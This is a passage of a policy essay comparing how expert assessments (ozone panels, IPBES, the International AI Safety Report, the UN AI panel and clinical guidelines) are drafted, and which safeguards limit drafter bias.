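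In *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that scientists feel they must speak with one voice, partly because they fear officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance. A group may then settle on what everyone can accept and leave out what its members dispute.

This is plausible, and it fits the example of the ten estimates. But the four people who wrote the 2013 paper on "least drama" also worked on the book, and the ozone and ice sheet cases appear in both, so the book isn't independent confirmation. A few detailed histories also can't show how often pressure to agree weakens a conclusion or how often it removes an exaggeration.

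### Caution that nobody drafted

Even if assessments understate risks, their drafters may not be responsible. If every member of a panel demands extra proof for dramatic claims, replacing the drafter changes little, because the panel will soften a bolder draft.

Brysse and colleagues describe a case that didn't involve an assessment. Many geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because they preferred gradual explanations to sudden catastrophes. Their caution came from their profession, since they had no industry lobby to fear and no joint text to negotiate.

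The sea level projections of 2007, which left out future changes in ice flow, are harder to classify. The team could have published a range of rough estimates instead, or described its figures as a probable lower bound. Brysse and colleagues consider the omission the less alarming choice and attribute it partly to who was on the team, though several members said in interviews that it was the best judgement possible at the time. A different team might have chosen differently, but it probably didn't matter who wrote up the decision.

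A drafter can also write cautiously to avoid a dispute that seems inevitable. The first draft is then already mild and nobody changes it, so the caution will look like the drafter's own bias to anyone comparing versions, even though the cause may be the rule that everyone has to agree.

It is unclear whether AI experts share climate scientists' habits. The UN panel's Preliminary Report notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. That suggests some experts underestimated AI's capabilities, but someone who does so can still overestimate its harms. The objection in the International AI Safety Report's one formal dissent was that the report was too gloomy.

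### One dissenter in five publications

The UK government's procedures require the report to acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree. The writers do this in the text, without naming the experts. For instance, the January 2025 report notes that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, while others consider it likely.

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel can have their unresolved objections printed in footnotes or an appendix. The procedures don't give writers or senior advisers this right, although a senior adviser may know far more about a disputed passage than a government-nominated official.

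Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, is the only person known to have used the option to record a differing view. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) ends with two notes from him under the heading "Differing views". In one, he called the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anybody did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

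Both notes are about tone and coverage, and neither disputes a particular finding. Drafters make choices about tone and coverage early, and reviewers find them hard to reverse. The notes are short, but a reader who shares Seoighe's worry can learn from them that at least one panel member raised it without success.

No later edition appears to include another dissent, though a footnote would be easy to miss. The contents page of the January 2025 report lists no section for differing views. In that report, Bengio and the other contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but don't say who disagrees with whom. After that report, members may not have had the option to record a dissent, because the rules on disputes covered only the first two publications.

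The lack of dissents is weak evidence of agreement. The writers may have dealt with every serious objection, or officials may have preferred not to argue in public. In 2026 the United States gave feedback and then withheld its name, so readers could see that it was missing but not which sentences, if any, it disputed. A two-line note in an appendix identifying any disputed sentences would have been more useful.

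### "Broad consensus" among forty

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no published equivalent of Seoighe's notes. In a disclaimer at the front of its Preliminary Report, the panel says the contents represent "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

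The disclaimer is honest, but it gives readers little information about how much support each statement had. It doesn't define "broad", so a given sentence may have had the support of 39 members, or 25. It also applies equally to every statement, from the uncontroversial one that more than a billion people use AI each week to the warnings about catastrophe.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has played down disagreements it was mandated to document. It calls on the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions and set out competing views where members differ. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism doesn't come from someone who opposed the idea.

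The paper overstates the panel's disagreement when it quotes the panel as noting that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote only that no member is *expected* to, so some members may well endorse them all.

There is a reasonable case for joint wording. A government that receives forty opinions can choose the one it likes, but a statement accepted by people with very different views is harder to dismiss. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe how opponents of climate science pick out the IPCC's less certain statements to argue that the whole field is unreliable. Most members have no expert opinion on most pages, so a vote on every sentence would mainly show which members had read it. The panel also had only about three months to work.

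These are good reasons not to publish forty separate opinions, but they don't justify hiding a major split. Every member could still sign a joint statement that reported the split, such as "Members' estimates ranged from under 1% to over 30%."

### Ordinary words with no fixed meaning

Neither AI assessment appears to define a scale of confidence or likelihood. The UK government doesn't ask for one in its procedures, and the contents page of the UN panel's report lists no section on such a scale. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel adopt calibrated language. For now, when the panel writes that something will "likely" happen, readers have to guess whether it means 55% or 95%.

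A report can also state the same finding with different levels of confidence in different places. The UN panel says in its main text that AI "can cut" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, but in its executive summary that AI "may have reduced" the work by that amount. The main text treats the saving as established, while the summary leaves open whether it happened. With a written confidence scale, someone would have had to decide which was right.

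Precise probabilities would often be a mistake, because nobody has a sound basis for saying that the chance of losing control of AI is 7% rather than 3%. Brysse and colleagues say that refusing to give an estimate "might be considered the ultimate version of under-prediction", which seems harsh when there is so little evidence. The IPCC's rules don't require a number in such cases. An AI panel could write "limited evidence, low agreement" beside a finding, and a minister would learn that the experts were divided and had little evidence.

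## How ozone and biodiversity assessments divide the work

Governments have acted thoroughly on the ozone assessments, although the drafters had no common scale for stating confidence. The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), which examined eight environmental assessments, criticised the ozone panels for treating uncertainty inconsistently, sometimes within a single panel. Yet countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the small UN office that serves the ozone treaties.

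The ozone experts gave a few organisers a great deal of power over the text, which no government had to approve. Biodiversity experts tried a somewhat similar approach in the 1990s with much less success, then moved to a design that spreads the power widely.

### How the ozone scientists write their report

Governments set the questions. In Rome in November 2019, they gave the Scientific Assessment Panel eight subjects for its 2022 report, according to the World Meteorological Organization's preface. Most were predictable, such as the state of the ozone layer and trends in the gases that damage it. One was solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The scientists answered that it could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay recovery, but they knew too little to say much more.

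The governments also asked the panels to report "any significant developments which, in their opinion, deserve such notice". Because the panels decide what deserves notice, the four co-chairs of the science panel can raise a subject no government asked about. In practice, the co-chairs are the ones who bring emerging issues to governments, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

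The co-chairs and their steering committee began work on the 2022 report early in 2020. That November they sent a draft outline to many scientists and policymakers, asking them to comment and suggest authors. They then revised the outline and recruited lead authors, who reworked the chapter plans with the committee online from February to April 2021. Ozone authors can therefore still argue for changes to the outline, whereas IPCC authors work from one that governments have already approved.

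The ozone assessment's author teams wrote four drafts. More than 100 outside experts reviewed the first and sent over 3,500 comments, or about 500 for each of the seven chapters. Working Group I of the IPCC received more than 20 times as many comments on the two drafts of its latest report. An ozone author or review editor could read all the comments on a chapter in a few days, so a good objection is much less likely to be overlooked.

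The 74 people who approved the executive summary in Geneva were hand-picked. The lead authors chose which of their co-authors would come, the review editors chose some reviewers, and the steering committee invited a few other leading experts. Most attendees were therefore chosen by the organisers or by someone the organisers had helped to select, so a person who thought the whole approach was wrong probably wouldn't have been there.

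On the other hand, these people knew the subject, and not all of them had written the text under review. The committee had drafted the summary, so the chapter authors could point out where it had misread their work. During the meeting, the group also drafted the list of highlights, which is the part a minister is most likely to read. A comparable meeting might have caught the mistaken 77% claim in the International AI Safety Report.

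### The 2026 ozone assessment

In 2022, the scientists approved the summary in July, but the last chapter drafts date from September, so in theory a chapter could still change after the summary had described it. The 2026 timetable, published by NOAA, addresses this weakness. Journals had to accept every cited paper by 1 June, and authors had to complete the final chapter drafts by 30 June, three weeks before the meeting in Geneva. The timetable also includes a second round of outside review, while the preface to the 2022 report describes only one.

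When governments met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November, they had the 55-page summary but not the published chapters. Anyone who wanted to check a sentence against the full evidence had to ask the scientists or wait for the chapters to be published.

The ozone assessment's leadership has changed gradually. David Fahey of NOAA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda co-chaired both the 2022 and the 2026 assessments. NOAA's *Authors, Contributors, and Reviewers* (2022) lists the two new co-chairs, Lucy Carpenter and Kenneth Jucks, on the nine-member steering committee for 2022. All four leaders of the 2026 assessment came from the group that drafted the previous summary. They know what went wrong last time and what governments found useful, but they are less likely than newcomers to notice the last report's blind spots, since they would have shared them.

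### Why a few organisers could do so much

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the standard account of how these assessments gained their influence. Parson argues that scientific claims about ozone had little effect on what governments and companies did, even when well known and well supported. The same claims had much more influence once an authoritative assessment stated them, because negotiators could no longer pick the expert they liked.

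During the 1970s and early 1980s, several American, British and international bodies published their own ozone assessments. The committees were small, and the American and British ones drew their scientists from their own countries, so other governments had little reason to accept the results. For the 1985 assessment, organisers brought in hundreds of scientists from many countries and got UN bodies, American agencies and the British and German governments to sponsor it jointly. The National Research Council credits that assessment with breaking ten years of deadlock, and countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

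A core group of experts had led the science assessments since 1981. The council writes that the leaders of the ozone panels had "unusual authority" over who took part, how the panels worked and exactly what the panels covered. The leaders also pressed reluctant scientists to agree on joint judgements, including some that went beyond the published literature.

The leaders directly influenced the reports by making the scientists draw overall conclusions from the papers, which many would otherwise have only summarised. This pressure seems to have improved the reports, since field observations and laboratory work later confirmed that man-made chemicals had caused the ozone hole. But if a leader had been wrong, the same pressure would have produced a confidently stated error under the names of hundreds of scientists.

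The chemistry left the leaders fewer ways to make mistakes. Chlorine and bromine cause most ozone depletion, and scientists combine them into a single number called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine. A bromine atom counts about 60 times as much as a chlorine atom because it destroys far more ozone. The panel can then describe any policy by the date when this number would return to its 1980 level.

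| Policy option in the 2022 assessment | Return to 1980 level over the middle latitudes |
|---|---|
| End emissions from chemicals that factories use as raw materials | Almost 4 years sooner |
| End emissions of methyl bromide from treating traded goods against pests | 2 years sooner |

A government can compare these options without knowing what a particular scientist means by "significant", and the panel doesn't have to recommend either one. A drafter could reorder the options or leave one out, but could hardly change a figure of two years to ten, because other scientists would redo the calculation.

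Success also made the organisers slow to change. The treaty asks for updates, but the science panel kept producing comprehensive reports after the main questions had been answered, and by 2007 the council thought each new one added little for the effort it took. Governments could have asked for shorter reports, but the people who run a large assessment are not the most likely to suggest them.

This evidence comes from a single historical case, and the sources aren't fully independent, since the council's account of the 1985 breakthrough cites both Parson and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Many scholars treat the Montreal Protocol as a model for other treaties, but E-International Relations cautions that it arose from specific circumstances. If the substitutes for these chemicals had been unworkable, the same reports with the same leaders might have achieved much less.

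### Asking the affected industries

Another of the ozone treaty's panels, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, breaks most of the usual rules for assessments. It advises governments on whether industries can manage without a harmful chemical, and many of its experts have come from the companies that made or used those chemicals.

Before the treaty, industry effectively had a monopoly on this knowledge. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Parson recalls two studies of how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The think tank Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25%, and the US National Academy of Sciences by at most 50%, whatever it was willing to pay. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the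 industry and show that these estimates were too low. CFCs were later almost eliminated, which suggests that the estimates were far too pessimistic.

The panel's organisers overcame this obstacle by inviting the engineers into confidential working groups of senior experts from firms with the same technical problem, such as making insulating foam without CFCs. The groups worked quickly and informally, without outside review of what they wrote. Organisers relied on members to catch each other's self-serving claims, because the members had overlapping knowledge and competing interests. If one foam maker said that a substitute was impossible, a rival who was already testing it could disagree.

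This worked well. The groups nearly always reached consensus, and in the few cases where they couldn't, they printed the minority's view. The National Research Council calls the panel the "single area of conspicuous success" in involving such experts. The meetings also helped companies solve the problems they were assessing. As governments tightened the controls, firms had more reason to find substitutes, and the next assessment could report more progress.

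The organisers had the groups mostly ignore costs, which let the work begin. Engineers can usually tell whether a substitute works, but its cost depends on how fast the technology improves, which is much easier to argue about. The council doubts that other assessments can copy this approach, because governments can't always assume that innovation will make the costs small.

The design also depended on companies wanting to know what could replace CFCs. Once a firm knew that CFCs would be phased out, it gained from learning about the alternatives early. Later, the main companies became less interested in the questions governments still needed to settle, and the panel found it harder to recruit. By 2007 the panel's long run of success had also provoked a backlash from people who wanted to return it to political control.

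### The methyl bromide dispute

Farmers fumigated soil with the pesticide methyl bromide before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except where governments agreed that a use was critical. A country would nominate a use, a committee of the technology panel would examine the case, and the governments would decide, usually following the panel's advice.

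*The Ozone Secretariat* (Bauer 2007) describes how the California Strawberry Association and golf course groundskeepers lobbied the US government to seek more and more exemptions. The government then repeatedly angered other delegations by obscuring or withholding data about the companies that produced the chemical. A US court later ordered it to disclose the data.

The foam makers had wanted to know how to give up CFCs, whereas the growers wanted to show that they couldn't give up methyl bromide. In a working group whose members all benefit from the same exemption, only those who also sell a rival product have much reason to expose a weak argument for it. The committee's advice also depended on what the applicants and their governments chose to reveal, and good drafting can't make up for figures they withhold.

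Bauer says little about what went on inside the committee, because he did not study the technology panel in depth. His account shows that an industry influenced a government and that the government restricted information, but not that industry members slanted the panel's text. Government employees can have interests too. One of the panel's co-chairs, Bella Maranion, declares on the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page that she works full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

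The dispute has faded but not quite ended. The committee still issued a report on critical-use requests in 2024, and in November 2026 governments decided that it normally needs to report only every two years. The phase-out never covered quarantine treatments of traded goods, so the science panel can still list them as an opportunity.

Governments have kept the power to reorganise the panel. At the same meeting they restructured its committee on medical and chemical uses and agreed to hold some technical meetings in person less often. They present these changes mainly as a way to save money, which is probably true, but they also have reason to care how the panel works because it estimates how much money poorer countries need to comply. Its first estimate for 2027–2029 got particular attention in July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).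 In Kigali governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

### The secretariat in Nairobi

The ozone scientists and engineers write their own reports, but the secretariat in Nairobi still has power because it drafts the decisions that governments then adopt.

The secretariat had about 18 people, including six to eight programme officers, when Bauer studied it, and it spent roughly nine-tenths of its budget on running meetings. He interviewed the staff in 2003, attended a negotiation in Montreal in 2004 and returned for another interview in 2006. He also wrote the chapter on the secretariat, *The ozone secretariat: the good shepherd of ozone politics*, in *Managers of Global Change*, a 2009 book on international environmental staff.

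The head of the secretariat played down its influence, telling Bauer that a draft means nothing until governments adopt it. Several of his officers disagreed. They said that delegates often knew less about the treaty than the officers did and treated the secretariat's drafts as authoritative. The officers could also guess which passages would cause trouble, and word them so that governments would accept them or, occasionally, overlook them.

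For example, an officer might add a line to a draft decision telling the secretariat to monitor how well countries are meeting an obligation. If nobody objects, the secretariat has a mandate to ask awkward questions about it at later meetings. A government that dislikes the line has to ask for its removal, which also helps the officer because it draws everyone's attention to the obligation the government hoped they would forget.

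This is good evidence that staff believe they have influence, and the mechanism makes sense, but it is weaker evidence of how much influence they have. The head of an office that depends on governments' trust has reason to sound modest, while an officer talking to a researcher may enjoy sounding important. Bauer doesn't compare the secretariat's drafts with the decisions governments adopted, which would show how often governments accept a line like this. He concludes that the secretariat's influence was moderate, though large for such a small office. Parson's book can't resolve the question, because only two of its 124 interviews were with officials of the UN Environment Programme, to which the secretariat belongs.

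Bauer also gives much of the credit to individuals. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme during the treaty negotiations, and Madhava Sarma, who then led the secretariat, often worked out compromises privately before formal talks began. Staff described the secretariat's head in 2003 as more cautious. The rules had not changed much, so a secretariat's influence seems to depend a good deal on who leads it. More recent research, including *International Public Administrations in Environmental Governance*, treats secretariat staff as partly independent actors with their own interests.

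None of this shows that staff changed a scientific finding. If staff influence an assessment, they most likely do so through the questions it addresses, because governments set the panels' terms of reference in the kind of decision that the secretariat drafts. It is not known whether staff suggested any of the eight subjects in the 2022 list.

### A biodiversity report that governments ignored

The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 shows that an expert-led report can fail even when the science is respectable. The UN Environment Programme ran it to provide a scientific basis for the new biodiversity treaty. About 1,100 experts helped write or review it, and the organisers chose them by following the IPCC's procedures.

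The treaty's member countries hadn't asked for the assessment. According to the National Research Council, the organisers didn't involve those countries during the work and simply delivered the finished reports to them. The members never formally accepted the assessment or used it in their own work. Governments were wary of advice from an independent group on a subject where property rights were a major concern. Some experts from developing countries also felt that the report neglected their views on issues such as patents on basmati rice.

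The council mentions that readers found the documents too long, with a 56-page summary. But the executive summary of the 2022 ozone assessment is also 56 pages, and governments use it. Delegates will read a long document if it answers their own questions.

The assessment was also short of money. Its small support staff in Nairobi struggled to help with many stages of the work, and a planned version for general readers never appeared. Having too few staff can therefore weaken an assessment, as can having staff with too much influence.

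### How IPBES spreads the power

Governments founded IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity platform, in 2012. This time they put themselves in charge, both choosing which assessments to commission and approving the summaries. IPBES divides the rest of the work among more groups than the ozone panel does.

| Part of IPBES | Who is in it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau | 10 people, two from each UN region | Administration and running meetings |
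| Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | 25 experts, five from each UN region | Choosing authors and overseeing scientific methods |
| Secretariat | Permanent staff in Bonn | Organising the whole programme |
| Technical support units | Small teams in host institutions | Day-to-day help for one assessment or task |

Under this arrangement, no single group picks the authors, drafts the summary and approves it, whereas the ozone organisers come close to doing all three. Many of the people who work most closely on the text are also employed by other organisations. UNESCO, for example, has hosted the unit on Indigenous and local knowledge.

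The unit that supported an assessment of scenarios and models, completed in 2016, was based at PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. PBL builds such models itself, and Detlef van Vuuren, whose modelling work the IPCC cited often, has long worked there. An institute without modellers would have been poorly suited to host the unit, but critics of the models might reasonably have asked who was checking PBL's work.

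### Settling arguments with a list

Biodiversity experts disagree about more basic things than ozone chemists do, including some that no measurement can settle. For example, an economist may describe a forest by the services it provides, while an Indigenous community may regard it as a relative.

Jasper Montana studied how IPBES handled such disagreements in *Accommodating Consensus and Diversity in Environmental Knowledge Production* (2017). He argues that it often ended them by using typologies, or lists of categories. The experts gave each view a place in the same scheme instead of choosing between them. For example, in the diagram at the centre of the IPBES conceptual framework, the box for nature contains "biodiversity and ecosystems" for scientists and "Mother Earth" for people who prefer that term.

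This is a clever way to keep everyone involved, and it's more honest than pretending they agree. But somebody still has to name the boxes and decide how many there are, and later drafters will organise their evidence to fit them.

Ecologists and economists had spent years developing the idea of ecosystem services, and the term is in IPBES's full name. In 2018 Sandra Díaz and colleagues argued in *Science* for replacing it with "nature's contributions to people", which they thought gave culture and Indigenous knowledge a more central role. Díaz was then a co-chair of the IPBES global assessment, and Robert Watson, a co-author, chaired IPBES itself. Watson had also led the 1985 ozone assessment and chaired the IPCC, so he may have influenced the design of more environmental assessments than anyone else.

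Researchers on ecosystem services objected strongly. Leon Braat, who edited a journal on the subject, replied that the existing idea already covered culture and many kinds of value, and that the new one was less of an advance than its supporters claimed. The older definitions did include cultural services, but most studies that used them were about ecology or money.

The new scheme had 18 categories, and in 2019 IPBES reported the well-known finding that 14 of them had declined since 1970. Food and animal feed together make up one of the four that didn't decline. If the designers had counted crops, livestock and fish separately, and all three had grown, the result would have been 14 out of 20, or 70% instead of 78%, with no difference in the state of nature. The finding isn't wrong, and the broad conclusion would hold under most reasonable lists of categories, but the precise fraction depends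 partly on how the designers drew the categories.

Line-by-line approval does little to check this kind of influence, because delegates argue about sentences that already use the scheme. The vocabulary was still in use in February 2026, when governments meeting in Manchester approved an assessment of how business affects and depends on biodiversity. Its official title includes "nature's contributions to people".

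Approval doesn't always remove uncomfortable ideas either. At a meeting in Windhoek in December 2024, governments approved the summary of an assessment on transformative change, which lists the unequal concentration of power and wealth among the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. Many governments must have found that awkward. Perhaps it survived because it was general and didn't name any country. The IPCC's missing figures on emissions, by contrast, sorted countries into groups.

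### What AI assessments share with them

| Assessment | Who had most drafting power | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone science | Co-chairs, steering committee and lead authors | Outside reviewers, a meeting of 74 scientists, and measurements of the air |
| Ozone technology | Working groups of industry and government experts | Rivals in the same group, and governments deciding whether to follow the advice |
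| IPBES | Co-chairs and authors, using concepts that a few experts developed | Published comments, and line-by-line approval by governments |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the writing group | Reviewers and advisers, whose comments the chair can reject |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Working groups and the editorial group | The other members |

The International AI Safety Report is more like the ozone science assessment than IPBES. In both, a trusted leader chooses the writers, governments can't veto a sentence, and the same advisers return from one edition to the next. Supporters of a strong chair can fairly cite the ozone record, although the ozone leaders had help that Yoshua Bengio and his writers mostly lack.

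The ozone panel studies only one layer of the atmosphere and the gases that affect it, and the governments that read its reports can ban those gases. An AI assessment has to cover cyberattacks, jobs, biological weapons and more, and a reader who trusts the experts on one of these subjects has no particular reason to trust them on another. Its drafters also have far more choices than the ozone panel about what to include and what to put first. This makes AI more like biodiversity, where the list of categories itself implied part of the conclusion.

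The ozone scientists also had measurements that no company or government controlled. In 2022 they reported that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, were as much as eight times larger than expected. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, so they could detect the gas even if nobody reported emitting it. Four years later in Kigali, governments were still asking the panel to help explain the gap between measured and expected emissions.

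AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which scientists can sample independently. Outside testers can examine released models, and their results have become an important check on what companies say. But they need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or its records of how people use its models. There is also no single measure of AI risk comparable to stratospheric chlorine. Test scores come closest, but they become less informative as models improve.

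AI assessments come closest to meeting the condition of a small community. About 230 scientists contributed to the 2022 ozone assessment, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 92 authors, several of whom also work on other AI reports. But a small community whose members know each other isn't enough. Ozone scientists could settle many of their disputes with another measurement, so a sceptic could lose an argument and stay in the group. AI experts still disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, and the next test result may not persuade either side.

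An AI assessment also can't count on rival companies to correct each other as the foam makers did. Rival developers reviewed the International AI Safety Report, and the 77% claim still got through. Rivals have less reason to challenge a claim that makes AI in general look impressive than one that makes a single company look better than the rest. The foam makers also had a deadline after which the old chemicals would be illegal, and AI companies face no comparable deadline.

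The UN panel's September brief comes closest to the ozone model because it addresses a limited question about a single incident. The drafters could draw on METR's investigation, but they still had to rely on OpenAI, a company under examination, for much of the information about what happened. The methyl bromide committee similarly had to rely on governments that wanted exemptions.

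## Safeguards against drafter bias

Some of the best evidence on how to restrain drafters comes from medicine. Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment, raise much the same problem as AI assessments, because a few people read the studies and write the text, and a larger panel puts its name to the result. Medical organisations have tried many of the safeguards that critics now recommend for AI assessments, and researchers have checked how some of them worked and found that a few worked badly.

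### Separating the evidence from the verdict

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) sets out eight standards that an American expert committee wrote at Congress's request. The standards require guideline developers to disclose publicly how they work and who funds them, limit conflicts of interest, assemble a varied panel and start from a systematic review, a search for all the relevant studies under rules fixed in advance. Developers must then rate the evidence, word their recommendations clearly, send the draft to outside reviewers and update the guideline when important new evidence appears.

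A systematic review limits a drafter's freedom. One team collects and summarises the studies, and a panel uses them to decide what doctors should do. The reviewers have to list every trial that meets the inclusion rules, so they can't quietly leave out an awkward one, and panel members still see the trials they dislike in the table. The two groups aren't completely separate, because the committee asked them to discuss the review's scope, methods and results.

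Many reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate evidence, and more than 70 organisations have adopted it, according to *A guide to GRADE guidelines for the readers of JTH*. For each question, reviewers check the evidence for specific weaknesses, such as biased studies or conflicting results, and then rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The panel then weighs benefits, harms, costs and patients' values, and makes a strong or a weak recommendation. An AI panel that makes no recommendations would need only the certainty ratings.

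GRADE still leaves room for judgement. *When probiotics guidelines differ* explains that panels may disagree about how much to mark down imprecise results, so two groups can apply GRADE to the same studies and reach different conclusions. GRADE also takes time, but *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* reports its defenders' reply that the questions are complicated anyway and that a fixed structure saves work.

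A bigger problem for AI is that GRADE suits clinical trials best. In *It's Not Smooth Sailing*, a study of Australian public health guidelines, committee members complained that the rules kept downgrading relevant evidence. One said the standards were "designed mainly in the medical domain and drug domain". Most AI evidence consists of test scores, incident reports and company disclosures, so a strict medical scale might rate nearly everything "low" and be little help to a minister. An AI panel would need its own rules on where to search, when to accept a preprint and how to label a company's tests of its own product. Whoever writes these rules can also influence the conclusions, for instance by banning preprints, which would exclude much of the latest research.

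The separation is often less strict than it sounds. *Development of the Italian Clinical Practice Guidelines on Bariatric and Metabolic Surgery* states that the evidence team took no part in defining the recommendations, but a paragraph later it states that everyone on the team helped develop all of them. For a milk allergy guideline, *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action*, the evidence team also drafted tables on costs, fairness and patients' preferences, so the panel was again correcting a draft written by others.

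### Does the separation change the advice?

The American College of Chest Physicians came closest to testing such safeguards when it changed its rules for the ninth edition of its guidelines on blood clots. It gave the main responsibility for each chapter to a methodologist, meaning a specialist in assessing evidence rather than in treating clots. Experts with serious conflicts of interest could contribute but couldn't vote on the recommendations concerned. Not everyone liked these rules. *Methodologists and context experts disagreed regarding managing conflicts of interest* describes the split.

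The new edition had more weak recommendations and fewer strong ones, which *A guide to GRADE guidelines for the readers of JTH* attributes to following GRADE more closely. That suggests the old experts had been overconfident. But the college also tightened its conflict rules and changed how it treated patients' preferences, so we can't tell how much the separation contributed. The more cautious recommendations also aren't necessarily better.

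There is better evidence on a related question, whether it matters who reviews the evidence. Medtronic makes a protein called rhBMP-2 that surgeons use to help fuse bones in the spine. After a controversy over the protein's side effects, the company gave its trial data to a project at Yale University, which hired two respected teams to review them, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) describe the reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews*. Both teams had the same aims, funding, deadline and data, covering 17 trials and 2,091 patients. Neither saw the other's methods or findings until both had published.

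| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Combined all types of surgery | Analysed types of surgery separately |
| Chance of successful fusion, relative to other treatment | 1.14 (significant) | 1.05 and 1.16 for two types of surgery (neither significant) |
| Cancer risk after 24 months, relative to other treatment | Not reported | 3.45 (significant) |
| Cancer risk after 48 months, relative to other treatment | 1.98 (not significant) | 1.82 (not significant) |
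| Conclusion about benefits | More successful fusions, but too little pain relief to matter | No proven advantage over a bone graft |

A figure of 1.14 means that fusion was 14% more likely with the protein. Oregon's estimate for one type of surgery was a little higher than York's, but it came from fewer patients, so Oregon couldn't rule out chance. The teams' numbers were much closer than their conclusions. The conclusions differed mostly because of choices that a reader of only one report would never have noticed, such as whether to divide up the patients and whether to report cancer cases after two years.

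Low and colleagues call the importance of these differences "debatable", but some of them had run the project or worked on one of the reviews, so they weren't neutral. Neither team was enthusiastic about the product. Still, both were specialist teams working under much stricter rules than any AI assessment has, and drafters with looser rules and messier evidence probably differ more.

### A committee that can say no

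IPCC review editors can object to a chapter but can't block it. At the World Health Organization (WHO), a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside advisers examines each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and can block it at either point. WHO set up the committee after research published in 2007 found that WHO recommendations relied mainly on expert opinion. The organization had had rules for writing guidelines since 2003, but no effective way to enforce them.

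Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten approved guidelines with ten older ones from the same departments. The average score rose from 31% to 68% for rigour and from 21% to 74% for editorial independence. Seven of the ten pairs improved on almost every measure, while the other three improved little or got worse.

The scorers knew which guidelines were new, and methods may have been improving anyway. But three recent documents that hadn't gone through the committee scored about as badly as the old ones, which makes it more likely that the committee contributed to the improvement. The scores measure how a group worked and what it disclosed, not whether its advice was right.

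Some departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report". One director told Sinclair and colleagues that the process was a "monstrous bureaucracy". Staff recalled that the committee had nearly collapsed in 2010 and 2011. Other staff had feared the "guideline police" at first but came to value their help.

An AI assessment could let three or four people outside the writing team hold back a section if the drafters had ignored a serious comment. These reviewers shouldn't be able to rewrite the section, because that would make them drafters too, and the chair shouldn't appoint them. This power would have to cover every kind of publication, or the UN panel could move a disputed passage from its annual report into a thematic brief.

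### Letting outsiders see the changes

The Institute of Medicine asks guideline developers to make a draft public, record in writing why they did or didn't act on each reviewer's comments, and keep reviewers' names confidential unless the reviewers agree otherwise. Confidentiality partly answers the worry that officials and companies would say less if AI assessments published their comments. The organisers could publish each comment with a label such as "company" or "government" instead of a name, though in a small field people would sometimes guess who wrote it.

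The staff could release every draft that went to the whole panel, with tracked changes and a short reason for each change to a finding. This would take little work, since the files already exist. Publishing drafts and comments does help people trace mistakes, as with the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers, but no study seems to show that drafters write more fairly when they know outsiders will read their drafts. They might settle the difficult points by phone instead. Critics can also present any deleted sentence as a suppressed truth, even if the drafters deleted it because it was wrong.

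Changing the drafters between editions is another safeguard, but a weaker one if the same chair picks every team, as with the International AI Safety Report.

An organiser could pair two drafters who disagree, for example one who thinks AI agents may soon escape human control and one who considers that far-fetched. Each would have to accept the other's description of the evidence. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. It should work well on a narrow factual question, but on a broad one the pair might agree only on wording too vague to be useful. The person who chooses the pair also decides which disagreement matters.

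### Recording what members think

Panel members could write down their own estimates before they see a draft, as the IPCC's guidance suggests for its authors. Someone outside the drafting team would send each member about ten questions, allowing "don't know" as an answer, and ask the same questions again once the text was final. The panel would publish the spread of answers without names.

The case for recording members' opinions before drafting begins rests mainly on the anchoring experiments. Recording opinions wouldn't stop a draft from pulling members towards it, but it would let the panel notice if, say, the median estimate of some risk had doubled after the draft arrived. Members may have changed their minds for good reasons, but somebody could then ask what the reasons were. This might take each member an hour. The main weakness is that a staff member who words the questions badly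 can slant the answers.

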